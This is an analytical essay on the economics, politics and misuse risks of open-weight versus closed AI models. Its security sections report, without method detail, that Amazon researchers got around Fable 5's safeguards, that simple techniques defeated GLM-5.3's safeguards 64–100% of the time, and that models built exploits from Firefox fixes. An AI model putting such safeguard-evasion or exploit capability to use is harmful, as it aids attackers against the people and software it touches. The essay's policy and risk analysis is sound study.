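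In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, said the use of open models had surged over the previous quarter because the flagship closed ones were "too expensive".

OpenRouter is a favourable setting for open models because its customers are mostly developers who want to compare models and switch between them easily. Its data exclude people who use ChatGPT through its own app, and customers such as a bank with a direct contract with Anthropic. But they also exclude companies and hobbyists who run open models on their own machines.

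More than half of OpenRouter's usage comes from outside the United States. The work is also unusual, with programming and role-playing games accounting for much of the traffic. In 2025, role-play, casual chat and other entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's usage on OpenRouter. A few popular games or programming tools could therefore change the totals even if most ordinary businesses changed nothing.

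By contrast, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for about 88% of US enterprise use of language models through APIs. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. The gap between 88% and 23% comes partly from the kind of customer and partly from timing, because Menlo's estimate predates most of the shift on OpenRouter.

More recent data come from Vercel (2026), which hosts web applications and runs a gateway connecting them to AI models. Open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June. The shift seen on OpenRouter was therefore also happening among Vercel's customers, though it had not gone as far.

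### Tokens are not money

Open models processed 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but accounted for less than 4% of the spending. Anthropic's models processed 32% of the tokens and accounted for 61% of the spending. They also accounted for at least 72% of spending in every use that Vercel classified as high-stakes.

There is probably a similar pattern behind OpenRouter's token shares. Suppose the four laboratories' closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens and everything else costs $0.23, the averages from summer 2025. Of every 100 million tokens bought in July 2026, the four laboratories' 23 million would cost $42.78 and the other 77 million would cost $17.71. The laboratories would receive about 71% of the spending with 23% of the tokens. At the same prices, their 64% of tokens in January 2025 would have accounted for about 94% of spending.

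These spending shares are estimates based on 2025 prices, and the other 77% of tokens includes some closed models that cost more than $0.23. If about 8 percentage points of that 77% came from other closed models at $1.86, as Tunguz's figure roughly implies, the four laboratories' share of spending would fall to 58%, and closed models together would account for 78%. If the price gap were sixfold instead of eightfold, the original 71% would fall to about 64%.

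The 2025 prices roughly predict Vercel's figures. If open models had 29% of tokens at $0.23 and the rest cost $1.86, open models would take about 5% of spending, close to the measured share of just under 4%. Asplund found in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's own revenue per token had fallen by about 60% since March 2026, as use of cheap Chinese models grew.

One investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work. If open models handled that share at one-fiftieth of the price, and all queries were the same size, the remaining 5% would still account for about 72% of spending.

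OpenRouter's market is also small compared with the leading laboratories' revenue. Asplund estimates that OpenRouter was earning $140 million a year by July. If all of that came from the 5.5% fee it was charging in late 2025, its customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year on models. OpenAI alone had annualized revenue of about $12 billion in July 2025, according to Epoch AI data that Nagle and Yue cite. Moonshot's annualized revenue in June 2026 was $300 million, a fortieth of OpenAI's July 2025 figure.

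The price gap between open and closed models may shrink at the top of the market. Willison notes that K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol. If the gap shrinks, developers of open models could earn more per token, but customers would have less reason to switch from closed models.

Prices per token can also be misleading, because some models use many more tokens to finish a job. At launch, Kimi K3 cost half as much per output token as GPT-5.6 Sol. But running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of only 29%. xAI's Grok 4.5, a closed model that scored somewhat lower, cost $640 to run on the same tests.

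### How share prices reacted to R1 and K3

Investors have an incentive to work out who will lose money when a strong open model appears. Taboga compared share prices around the launches of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. The table shows some of the changes, from the close of trading on the first day to the close on the last:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
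| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

The American market as a whole fell by the same amount both times, but different companies' shares fell most. DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million on computing to train the model underlying R1, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. DeepSeek also charged less than a twentieth of what OpenAI charged for o1-preview. Investors seem to have concluded that AI would need fewer chips, which lowered Nvidia's share price.

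That conclusion was at least premature. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled, from $44 billion to $82 billion. Share prices showed what investors expected, but the fall in demand they feared did not happen.

K3 came with no comparable claim about costs, and Moonshot priced it much closer to the leading closed models. Taboga interprets the release as news of another serious supplier. Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 had been the best open model until then, and MiniMax sold similar models and had little other business. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish good open models but have other sources of income, and their shares held up.

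This fits premise 2 quite well, but Alphabet fits less well. It owns about as many complementary assets as any company in AI, yet it lost more than Microsoft did and more than the 1.8% that futures contracts linked to Anthropic lost. The comparison with Anthropic is weak because those contracts trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, perhaps among few buyers and sellers.

Other news could explain many of the changes. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods. In July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga did not try to separate the effects of this news from those of the models. Taboga also chose the dates from market commentary, which leaves some room for picking days that fit the story.

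Another problem with using the K3 episode as evidence about open weights is that Moonshot had not yet published the model's weights. Investors were reacting to a strong new service and a promise to release the model behind it. Zhipu might have lost nearly as much if Moonshot had planned to keep K3 closed.

### What happened in the bond market

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compares open and closed releases more directly, using interest rates on US government bonds. In theory, long-term rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone much richer or to kill everyone, because in both cases people have less reason to save.

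An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term rates fell around the release of major models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren added more open models, bringing the sample to 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, rates typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points for closed models and rose by about 0.1 points for open ones. Across all releases, the change was close to zero.

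The difference did not seem to depend on how good a model was or, among open models, on whether a Chinese company had built it. If investors were responding to openness, they might have expected open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or expected more companies to borrow money for their own AI systems. Either explanation would count against the idea that publishing weights makes no economic difference.

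The 47 releases have 31 trading days each, or 1,457 in total, but the study period contained only about 700, so a typical day fell within two releases' periods. Björkegren's main method allows for this by assuming that the effects of different releases add together. The contrast between open and closed releases held up best in further tests, while the rise around open releases alone was sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend. Companies may also choose release dates for reasons related to the economy. The study is weak evidence about who gains from open weights, though it is a good reason to look again when there are more data.

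### How the premises fare

The price data support premise 1 for models that have been out for some months, which many hosts sell cheaply. The support is weaker for the newest models, because K3's hosts mostly charge Moonshot's price and K3.1 Pro costs as much as a closed rival.

Premise 2 is harder to judge because customers who spend heavily on closed models may be paying for the service around the model, as the premise implies, or for a better model. On OpenRouter, a developer can replace Claude with an open model without changing suppliers, and Anthropic has no app or default placement to help it. Yet Anthropic earned far more there than anyone else in 2025, which suggests that much of the money paid for the model itself, or at least for its reputation.

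If so, the revenue figures that make open weights look unimportant also suggest that the best weights are very valuable. Releasing a model a few months behind the leader would then shift little revenue, but releasing one that matched the leader could shift a great deal. K3.1 Pro came close enough to the leader in November to provide a first test of this, but the usage and revenue figures here end too early to show the result.

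The Menlo and Vercel figures only indirectly support premise 3, that few firms hold what a successful AI business needs. They show that a few companies receive most of the money, which could also happen if those companies had the best models.

These data can't establish step 4, that open releases leave economic power where it was. Closed models' fortyfold growth on OpenRouter shows that their developers can prosper alongside open ones. But measuring how much power the releases took from closed developers would require knowing what those developers could have charged if nobody had published any weights.

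## Spreading capability and spreading power

Supporters of open models often say that publishing weights "democratises" AI, and they usually mean more than lower prices. They may mean that more people can use a capability, that more companies can earn money from it, or that more people have a say in how it develops. Any of these can happen without the others, so the claim that openness doesn't spread power may be right in one sense and wrong in another.

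### What "democratising AI" can mean

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found in *Democratising AI* that AI companies use "democratising" with four meanings: wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits and wider influence over decisions. Use and development both concern what people can do with a model, so both can count as capability.

OpenAI spread a capability widely through ChatGPT without releasing the model's weights. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, many for free, but OpenAI collects the revenue and decides how the model behaves.

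More companies can also start earning money from a model without offering customers anything new. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic's Claude models on their clouds, but most customers could already buy the same models from Anthropic, and Anthropic still decides how to train the next ones.

In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained an experimental model on the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes this project and Meta's Community Forums as promising first steps towards public control of AI. The participants gained some influence over a model but did not receive its weights or a share of the revenue. Their influence was limited because Anthropic chose the question and could have ignored the answer.

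Spreading capability and spreading power can conflict. Seger and colleagues point out that the public may prefer to restrict access to a dangerous system, as it does with some medicines, so giving more people a say can mean that fewer people use the system. The decision to release a model openly can also be undemocratic. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, defended publishing the company's image model by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling such powerful technology. But the public had not elected Stability AI either, and nobody could reverse the release.

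Someone who downloads a model does gain control over their own copy, but no say over what the developer builds next.

### The argument in *Nature*

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024, David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah West argue that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

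1. Companies call very different releases "open", and many of these withhold the training data and other important parts.
2. Even the most open release offers outsiders only transparency, reuse and extension. They can examine the model, use it in their own products and build on it.
3. Creating and selling large models also takes computing power, data, human labour and development software, and a few large companies control much of this.
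4. Publishing a model does not hand over these resources, so openness alone leaves power concentrated.
5. Large companies can use talk of openness to gain free work and favourable laws, which may concentrate power further.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but open weights provide less transparency than they seem to. Nobody can work out what a model will do by reading its trillions of weights, as a programmer often can by reading the code of ordinary software. Outsiders can test an open model much more thoroughly than a closed one, but without the training data they may not find out why it behaves as it does.

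The third premise adds labour and development software to the resources that Azoulay and colleagues listed. Labour includes the people who label data and rate a model's answers, often for low pay. Development software includes PyTorch, which Meta created and anyone can use for free. Work that outsiders build with it fits easily into Meta's own systems. Lee and colleagues documented Nvidia's growing role in llama.cpp, a more recent sign that large companies can shape free tools too.

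The last premise also applies to closed developers. A company that publishes models can ask lawmakers for lighter rules in the name of innovation, while one that sells closed models can ask for restrictions in the name of safety. Both may be sincere, but they would also benefit from the rules they ask for. Showing that these appeals make the industry more concentrated would require evidence that the rules or markets would have been different without them.

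The argument also predates the *Nature* paper. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, West and Whittaker, 2023), an earlier version, came out in August 2023, when Meta was the most prominent publisher of large open models. The *Nature* paper followed about two months before DeepSeek R1. Its account of a large company that publishes models to strengthen its other businesses fits Meta and Google much better than it fits Moonshot.

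Foster accepts that the leading companies have a great deal of power, but replies that even partly open releases spread know-how, cut costs and help other companies catch up. Moonshot, for example, based much of the layout of its Kimi K2 model on DeepSeek's published V3. Moonshot still needed investors, engineers and chips, so this doesn't refute the claim that openness alone is too little. But that claim is quite modest, because openness can be insufficient on its own and still matter. Cursor also needed customers, engineers and chips to build Composer 2, but it would have struggled without an open model to start from.

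### Why an unused model can matter

Foster's reply concerns companies that build on open models. A stronger reply is that open models also help customers who never use them, because they improve those customers' outside option, the best alternative they have if they refuse a deal. A closed developer has to match that alternative to keep them, as in the earlier worked example.

Releasing open weights also limits a provider's power to refuse service. Suppose a company gains $1 million a year from a closed model, after paying for it. An open model would be worth $850,000 a year, and switching would cost $100,000. If the provider cuts the company off, the company loses $250,000 in the first year and $150,000 in each later year. With no alternative, it would lose $1 million every year. The open model therefore makes the provider's threat much weaker, so the provider can't demand as many concessions,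 such as a promise not to build a competing product, in return for continued service.

A rival closed model can do the same, often better. The advantage of open weights is that a government can't recall downloaded copies, whereas it can order several closed providers to stop serving a customer.

Widder, Whittaker and West mainly examine who owns the resources behind AI. Their evidence doesn't settle whether customers have outside options, because customers can gain bargaining power even while the same companies own those resources.

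### If all open weights vanished overnight

If every published copy of every open model disappeared, including the copies on private machines, but the developers kept their originals, products built on those copies would stop working. A law firm that uses only Claude would notice no change until it had to renew its contract, when it would have fewer alternatives to cite in negotiations.

Prices for the best models might not rise much, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still compete. Moonshot could also keep selling K3.1 Pro through its own API. Prices for routine work would probably rise more, since open models are among the cheapest choices there and hosts would no longer compete to serve them.

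The larger loss would be customers' protection against being refused access, because every remaining model would have an owner who could withdraw it or be ordered by a government to do so. Moonshot would have created much of the same price pressure by building a good model and keeping the weights private, but customers have this protection only because it published them.

### If a company with no users got a frontier model

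Suppose a company with twenty employees, no customers and no data centre legally acquires the weights of the best closed model and the right to sell it. The company would probably become rich, because several cloud companies already have the machines and the customers, and they would bid against one another to host the model. If data and deployment access held all the value, the company would have gained almost nothing. Teece's theory also predicts that the company would profit, because an innovator with a well-protected product can license it when the other assets are easy to find.

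The company might not stay rich for long, because it has no staff, data or chips for training a successor. By Raschka's measure, the best open model was only about three months behind in early December, so the company would have little time to hire staff and buy data and chips.

If everyone received the weights on the same day, the company would have nothing special to sell. A low profit on a published model is therefore weak evidence of how valuable its weights are, because publishing them stops any one owner from charging much.

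Neither version gives the company or the public much say over the original developer's next model.

### When Anthropic switched off Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order forced the company to disable both versions for every customer, though its other models stayed available.

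Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government had issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers could get around some of Fable's safeguards. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the researchers' technique.

*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. A rival American model would not have been a safe alternative either. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

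Within days of the order, the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released its open-weight GLM-5.2. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes the company's statement that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of tokens on OpenRouter fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% two weeks later, while the share of Zhipu's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%. The figure of zero is too low, because the same analysis gives daily counts for an older GLM model that imply a share of 1% to 2%.

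Those figures don't show that customers replaced Fable with GLM. People often try a strong new model when it comes out, so GLM-5.2 would have gained users that month anyway. Many Fable users could return to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Fable had also been available for only three days, so few businesses depended on it.

Even so, the cut-off caught some customers unprepared. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Fortune (2026) that "almost nobody" had taken the possibility seriously, and warned that there was no ready alternative. An alternative protects a company much less if the company only starts testing and installing it on the day its provider cuts it off.

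Open models also did not stop the US government from issuing the order. The policy analyst Anton Leicht told Axios that no other country was close enough to the US in chips or data centres to make the Trump administration reconsider. The government may not have been trying to bargain. An analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interprets the order as a disputed safety measure that affected foreigners mainly because export control was the quickest legal tool. If so, open models could reduce the damage but could not have deterred the order, because the government wasn't asking the affected foreigners for anything.

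Open weights gave Anthropic an argument against the order. In the company's tests, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable had found in the Amazon report. Anthropic had a stake in this result because it wanted its product back on sale, and the new filter may have mattered more to the government than the comparison. But the comparison is an example of how an open model can affect a decision about a closed one even if no customers switch to it.

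A provider's power to refuse can also protect people. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A good open model would weaken such a refusal by giving the customer an alternative, which is also how it protects a business from an unfair supplier.

### When the outside option gets weaker

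An open model limits a closed developer's power only if customers would seriously consider using it. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap ones. If progress is fast and the premium is large, the United States will have the means and a reason to restrict access to the best models. Leading developers could increase the premium if they find ways to prevent distillation.

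If progress speeds up, open models can stay the same number of months behind the best models and still fall further behind in ability. Suppose that the amount of useful work the best models can do, on some measure, doubles every year. A model three months behind can then do about 84% as much as the leader. If the amount doubles every three months, it can do only half as much. As progress sped up, open developers would have to keep shortening the lag to offer customers the same protection.

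AI companies may also keep their best models for their own use. Customers can't use a cheap alternative to bargain over a model that isn't for sale. A company could use such a model to speed up its own research or compete with its former customers. An open model would still help people outside the company, but it would do little to limit what the company does with the better one.

The option also depends on someone continuing to publish, because old weights become a poorer substitute as closed models improve.

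### Open weights and national independence

Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reports that after the Fable order, the possibility of Washington using a "kill switch" on American AI became a pressing political issue abroad. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) mentions Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to American digital services because of US sanctions. It warns that keeping data and computers in France would not prevent the United States from cutting off an American service that runs on them.

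A downloaded model avoids that risk. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. Its author works for Reflection, a company that develops open models, but the comparison is fair for the copy a country already has. It is less fair for everything else, since the country may still need foreign chips, engineers and future models.

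An emergency copy need not be very expensive. The 1.56-terabyte file for Kimi K3 would fit in the memory of eight Nvidia B300 chips, which would cost about $350,000 to rent for a year at the $5 an hour per chip used earlier. Eight chips could serve only a small part of a government, and its staff would need to test the model and connect it to their systems in advance. If the United States later restricted chip sales, machines already in the country would still work, but the government would find it harder to expand the service.

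Governments have responded to this dependence in different ways. Gordon reports that South Korea is holding a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models, while Japan suggested turning to OpenAI for cyber defence, which would replace one American supplier with another. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) argues that managing the risks of dependence works better than building every layer at home. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no other country can match the abilities of the United States or China on its own, but these countries can preserve some choice by working together.

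Leicht wants Europe to combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) objects that this would deepen Europe's dependence, and she rejects the assumption that Europe has to rely on the leading American laboratories. Her position is much stronger if European companies can combine their data with open models that are nearly as good as the frontier models, and weaker if the frontier models' advantage grows.

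For now, such a plan would depend heavily on Chinese companies, which develop most of the widely used open models. The French AI and Digital Council treats heavy reliance on either American or Chinese models as a serious vulnerability. Washington can interrupt a closed American service that people are already using, while Beijing cannot switch off a Chinese model on a French server. Beijing could still discourage or restrict future releases, and it proposed new export controls on AI technology in October 2026. Chinese models may also give answers that follow Chinese political rules, which users would have to detect and correct.

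If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, other countries could still run K3.1 Pro, but newer open models would have to come from elsewhere. The best American open model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was about twice as far behind the closed models as K3.1 Pro was.

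## Does the economic argument carry over to misuse?

A company with an excellent model can still fail because it has no customers, too few chips or no security audit. Step 5 of the argument, that weights should matter little to safety policy, depends on similar shortages stopping people who want to use a model for harm. Many harms do require something scarce besides the model, but it is seldom the same thing that a business lacks.

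### What a wrongdoer can do without

A business has to serve many people well every day. When 8.8% of requests to Moonshot's own Kimi K3 service were failing in October, a bank would have had good reason to use another service, but a thief could have just sent a failed request again.

Poor reliability mainly raises a wrongdoer's costs. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task one time in twenty, and each attempt costs $50. Hardly any company would pay for a service that fails 95% of the time, but someone who needs a single success would spend $1,000 on average to get it. Repeated attempts work only if failures are cheap and draw no attention. If every failure alerts the victim, the wrongdoer may get only one or two tries.

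Wrongdoers also don't need an audit or a supplier who accepts legal liability. But they need privacy, often more than a business does, because an AI company that sees their activity can close their accounts and report them. Someone who runs a downloaded model avoids that risk. The sustainable-development institute IISD notes in a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

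### Why a small share of usage can mean a large share of harm

Open models accounted for less than 4% of spending on Vercel's gateway, but spending is a poor measure of their share of the harm. Suppose 95 million people use closed models, 5 million use open ones, and one person in 10,000 in each group attempts something harmful. Open models' share of the harm then depends on how many attempts the closed providers stop and what the people they stop do afterwards.

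| | Successes with closed models | Successes with open models | Open models' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers stop 99% of attempts | 95 | 500 | 84% |
| Providers stop 99%, and those people switch to open models | 95 | 9,905 | 99% |
| Providers stop half, and nobody switches | 4,750 | 500 | 10% |

In the example, every attempt succeeds unless a provider stops it, and a petty scam counts the same as a disaster. Despite these simplifications, a group with 5% of the users can account for nearly all the harm.

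As the last row shows, open weights add less to the risk of misuse if closed models are easy to misuse too. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. Closed providers can lower that rate, and some have, but doing so increases open models' share of the remaining harm.

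### What four kinds of harm require

Harmful projects need complementary assets just as businesses do:

| | What a model can supply | What else it takes | Who already has that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Convincing messages and conversations | Ways to reach victims and to collect and hide money | Organised criminals, who also sell it to others |
| Cyberattack | Programming, and skill at finding flaws | Targets worth attacking, and a way to profit | Criminal groups and states |
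| Biological harm | Knowledge and advice | Laboratory skill, equipment and materials | Trained scientists |
| State surveillance | Reading and summarising at enormous scale | Personal data and the power to act on them | Governments |

Of the kinds of misuse, fraud is the most like a business, because a large fraud has to reach many people, take their money and keep operating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI-assisted scams and fraud as well documented, but notes that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited. Taking payments from thousands of strangers without a bank noticing is probably harder than writing to them, so banks can still stop a lot of fraud, whichever model wrote the messages.

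However, criminals can rent much of what they lack. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools to people with less skill. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes a similar trade in access to victims' networks, payment channels and cyberweapons. In Teece's terms, these assets are closer to generic than specialised, so needing them is a weak barrier to misuse.

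When a software company fixes a security flaw, an expert can study the fix to find the flaw, then attack people who have not yet updated. Anthropic reports that a shortage of such experts used to limit these attacks but largely no longer does. In its tests, Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent fixes to the Firefox browser.

An attacker still has to find victims whose software has the flaw, reach them and profit from the attack. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, makes this point about a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but only if they visited it. Saxe agrees that no single task holds back most cybercrime, but draws a more worrying conclusion, because a model that runs privately could help with many of the tasks at once.

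Suppose an attack has five stages, each with an independent 50% chance of success, so the whole attack works about 3% of the time. A model that makes one stage certain to succeed raises this only to 6%, but a model that raises every stage to 80% raises it to 33%. The remaining obstacles therefore protect well against a model that helps with only one stage, but much less against one that helps with all of them.

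In biology, physical skill still seems to limit novices. In a 2025 randomised trial by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks, some with help from AI models and others with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit. The models it tested are also now well over a year old.

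Several AI companies were unwilling to rely on that barrier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Trained scientists already have the skill that novices lack. There are far fewer of them, and hardly any want to hurt anyone, but a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

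The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave Zhipu's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them. So its own safeguards probably don't prevent its misuse in biology, though something else might.

A government that wants to watch its citizens may already have the data, the police and the legal power. It used to lack enough people to read everything. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989, in a country of about 16 million. If 80 million people each sent 50 messages a day, averaging 30 tokens, a model could read them all for about $10 million a year. That assumes a price of $0.23 per million tokens, the average for open models in the summer of 2025. The government would also have to collect the messages and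 check the model's mistakes, but computing would hardly be an obstacle.

A closed provider can refuse such work, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, but it can't stop a government from doing it with a downloaded model. Rich states can train their own models, so open weights probably make the most difference to governments that have plenty of data on their citizens but no AI industry.

The hidden premise therefore fails as a general rule. It is closest to true for very large frauds, which need some of the same things as a business. Laboratory skill is a real barrier to biological harm, but figures on profits and market shares don't measure it. For surveillance, personal data are the scarce asset, which supports the part of step 5 about regulating data. But the governments that hold the data are often the best placed to misuse them.

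### Marginal risk and the debate of 2023 and 2024

Even if a model helps someone do harm, the marginal risk of publishing it may be small, because that person might have managed with a search engine or another model.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an early case for caution. They argued that developers might soon build some models too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Openness often makes ordinary software safer, because outsiders find faults and the maintainers send everyone a fix. Seger and colleagues doubted that AI models would benefit as much, since faults in a model are harder to repair and people with old copies may never install the repaired version. They suggested other ways to get many of the benefits of openness, such as releasing models in stages or giving researchers controlled access.

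In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues objected that many studies of misuse had left out the comparison that marginal risk requires. A study might show that a model could write a deceptive email, for example, without asking whether criminals had any trouble writing one themselves. They proposed six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
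2. Estimate how much of the risk exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences people already have.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models at the time added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use AI too. But they found that open image models had already made it easier to create fake sexual images of real people. For most other kinds of misuse, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to show how much risk, if any, open models added.

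The framework is useful, but its result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose ten developers each publish a slightly better model, and each release raises the number of successful attacks by 5%. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together the releases raise the number by 63% (1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63). A government setting a policy for all releases has to consider this combined effect, even though someone deciding on a single release may reasonably ignore the earlier ones.

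A powerful closed model also counts toward the baseline only if wrongdoers can use it. The first developer to publish a model with a dangerous new ability therefore adds much more risk than the second, even if the second model is just as capable.

### The gap in cybersecurity

Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for software flaws was reasonable for the models of the time, which were far weaker than today's. Mythos Preview could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, through its Project Glasswing programme.

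In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it.

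A full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with either version of Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. But the simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack, so real companies should be harder targets. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber work at its release but well behind the strongest closed American models.

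In August, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu gave selected security partners access first and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. On one benchmark for finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

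A broader comparison put it further behind. In October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combined several cybersecurity tests into an index for Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

| Model | Weights | Month | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | August 2026 | 160 |
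| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Leading in October 2026 | 171 |

The best open model in October therefore performed about as well as the best closed ones had in March or April, six to seven months earlier. The gap had not necessarily widened since July, because AISI counted from the closed model's release to the open model's release, while Epoch counted up to October. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 was only about five months behind. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

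For misuse, a model's rank matters less than whether it is good enough for a particular attack. GLM-5.3 may be as dangerous as a better model to a company with old, badly protected software. It may be no more dangerous than a worse model to a company with excellent defences.

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, but many people may not need to do that with GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests but never worked against Anthropic's protected Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and chose which techniques to try. Closed models are not immune, since Amazon researchers had gotten around some of Fable 5's safeguards a few months earlier.

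### Whether the predicted harm has arrived

Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in autumn 2026 that the warnings had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence of unusual damage. Lambert thought that even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", though with more cybersecurity incidents.

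A wave of announcements about serious flaws in widely used software followed, along with more reported hacks. Some people called this period "Black October". On 30 October Lambert largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted being nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" may be too mild a word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs.

Neither the quiet September nor the busy October settles the question. A rise in reported flaws can mean that defenders are finding more of them, which is good if they fix the flaws quickly. Some attackers may have used closed models, or no AI at all. Connecting the increase to open weights would require evidence of which models attackers used, which is hard to get when they run models on their own machines.

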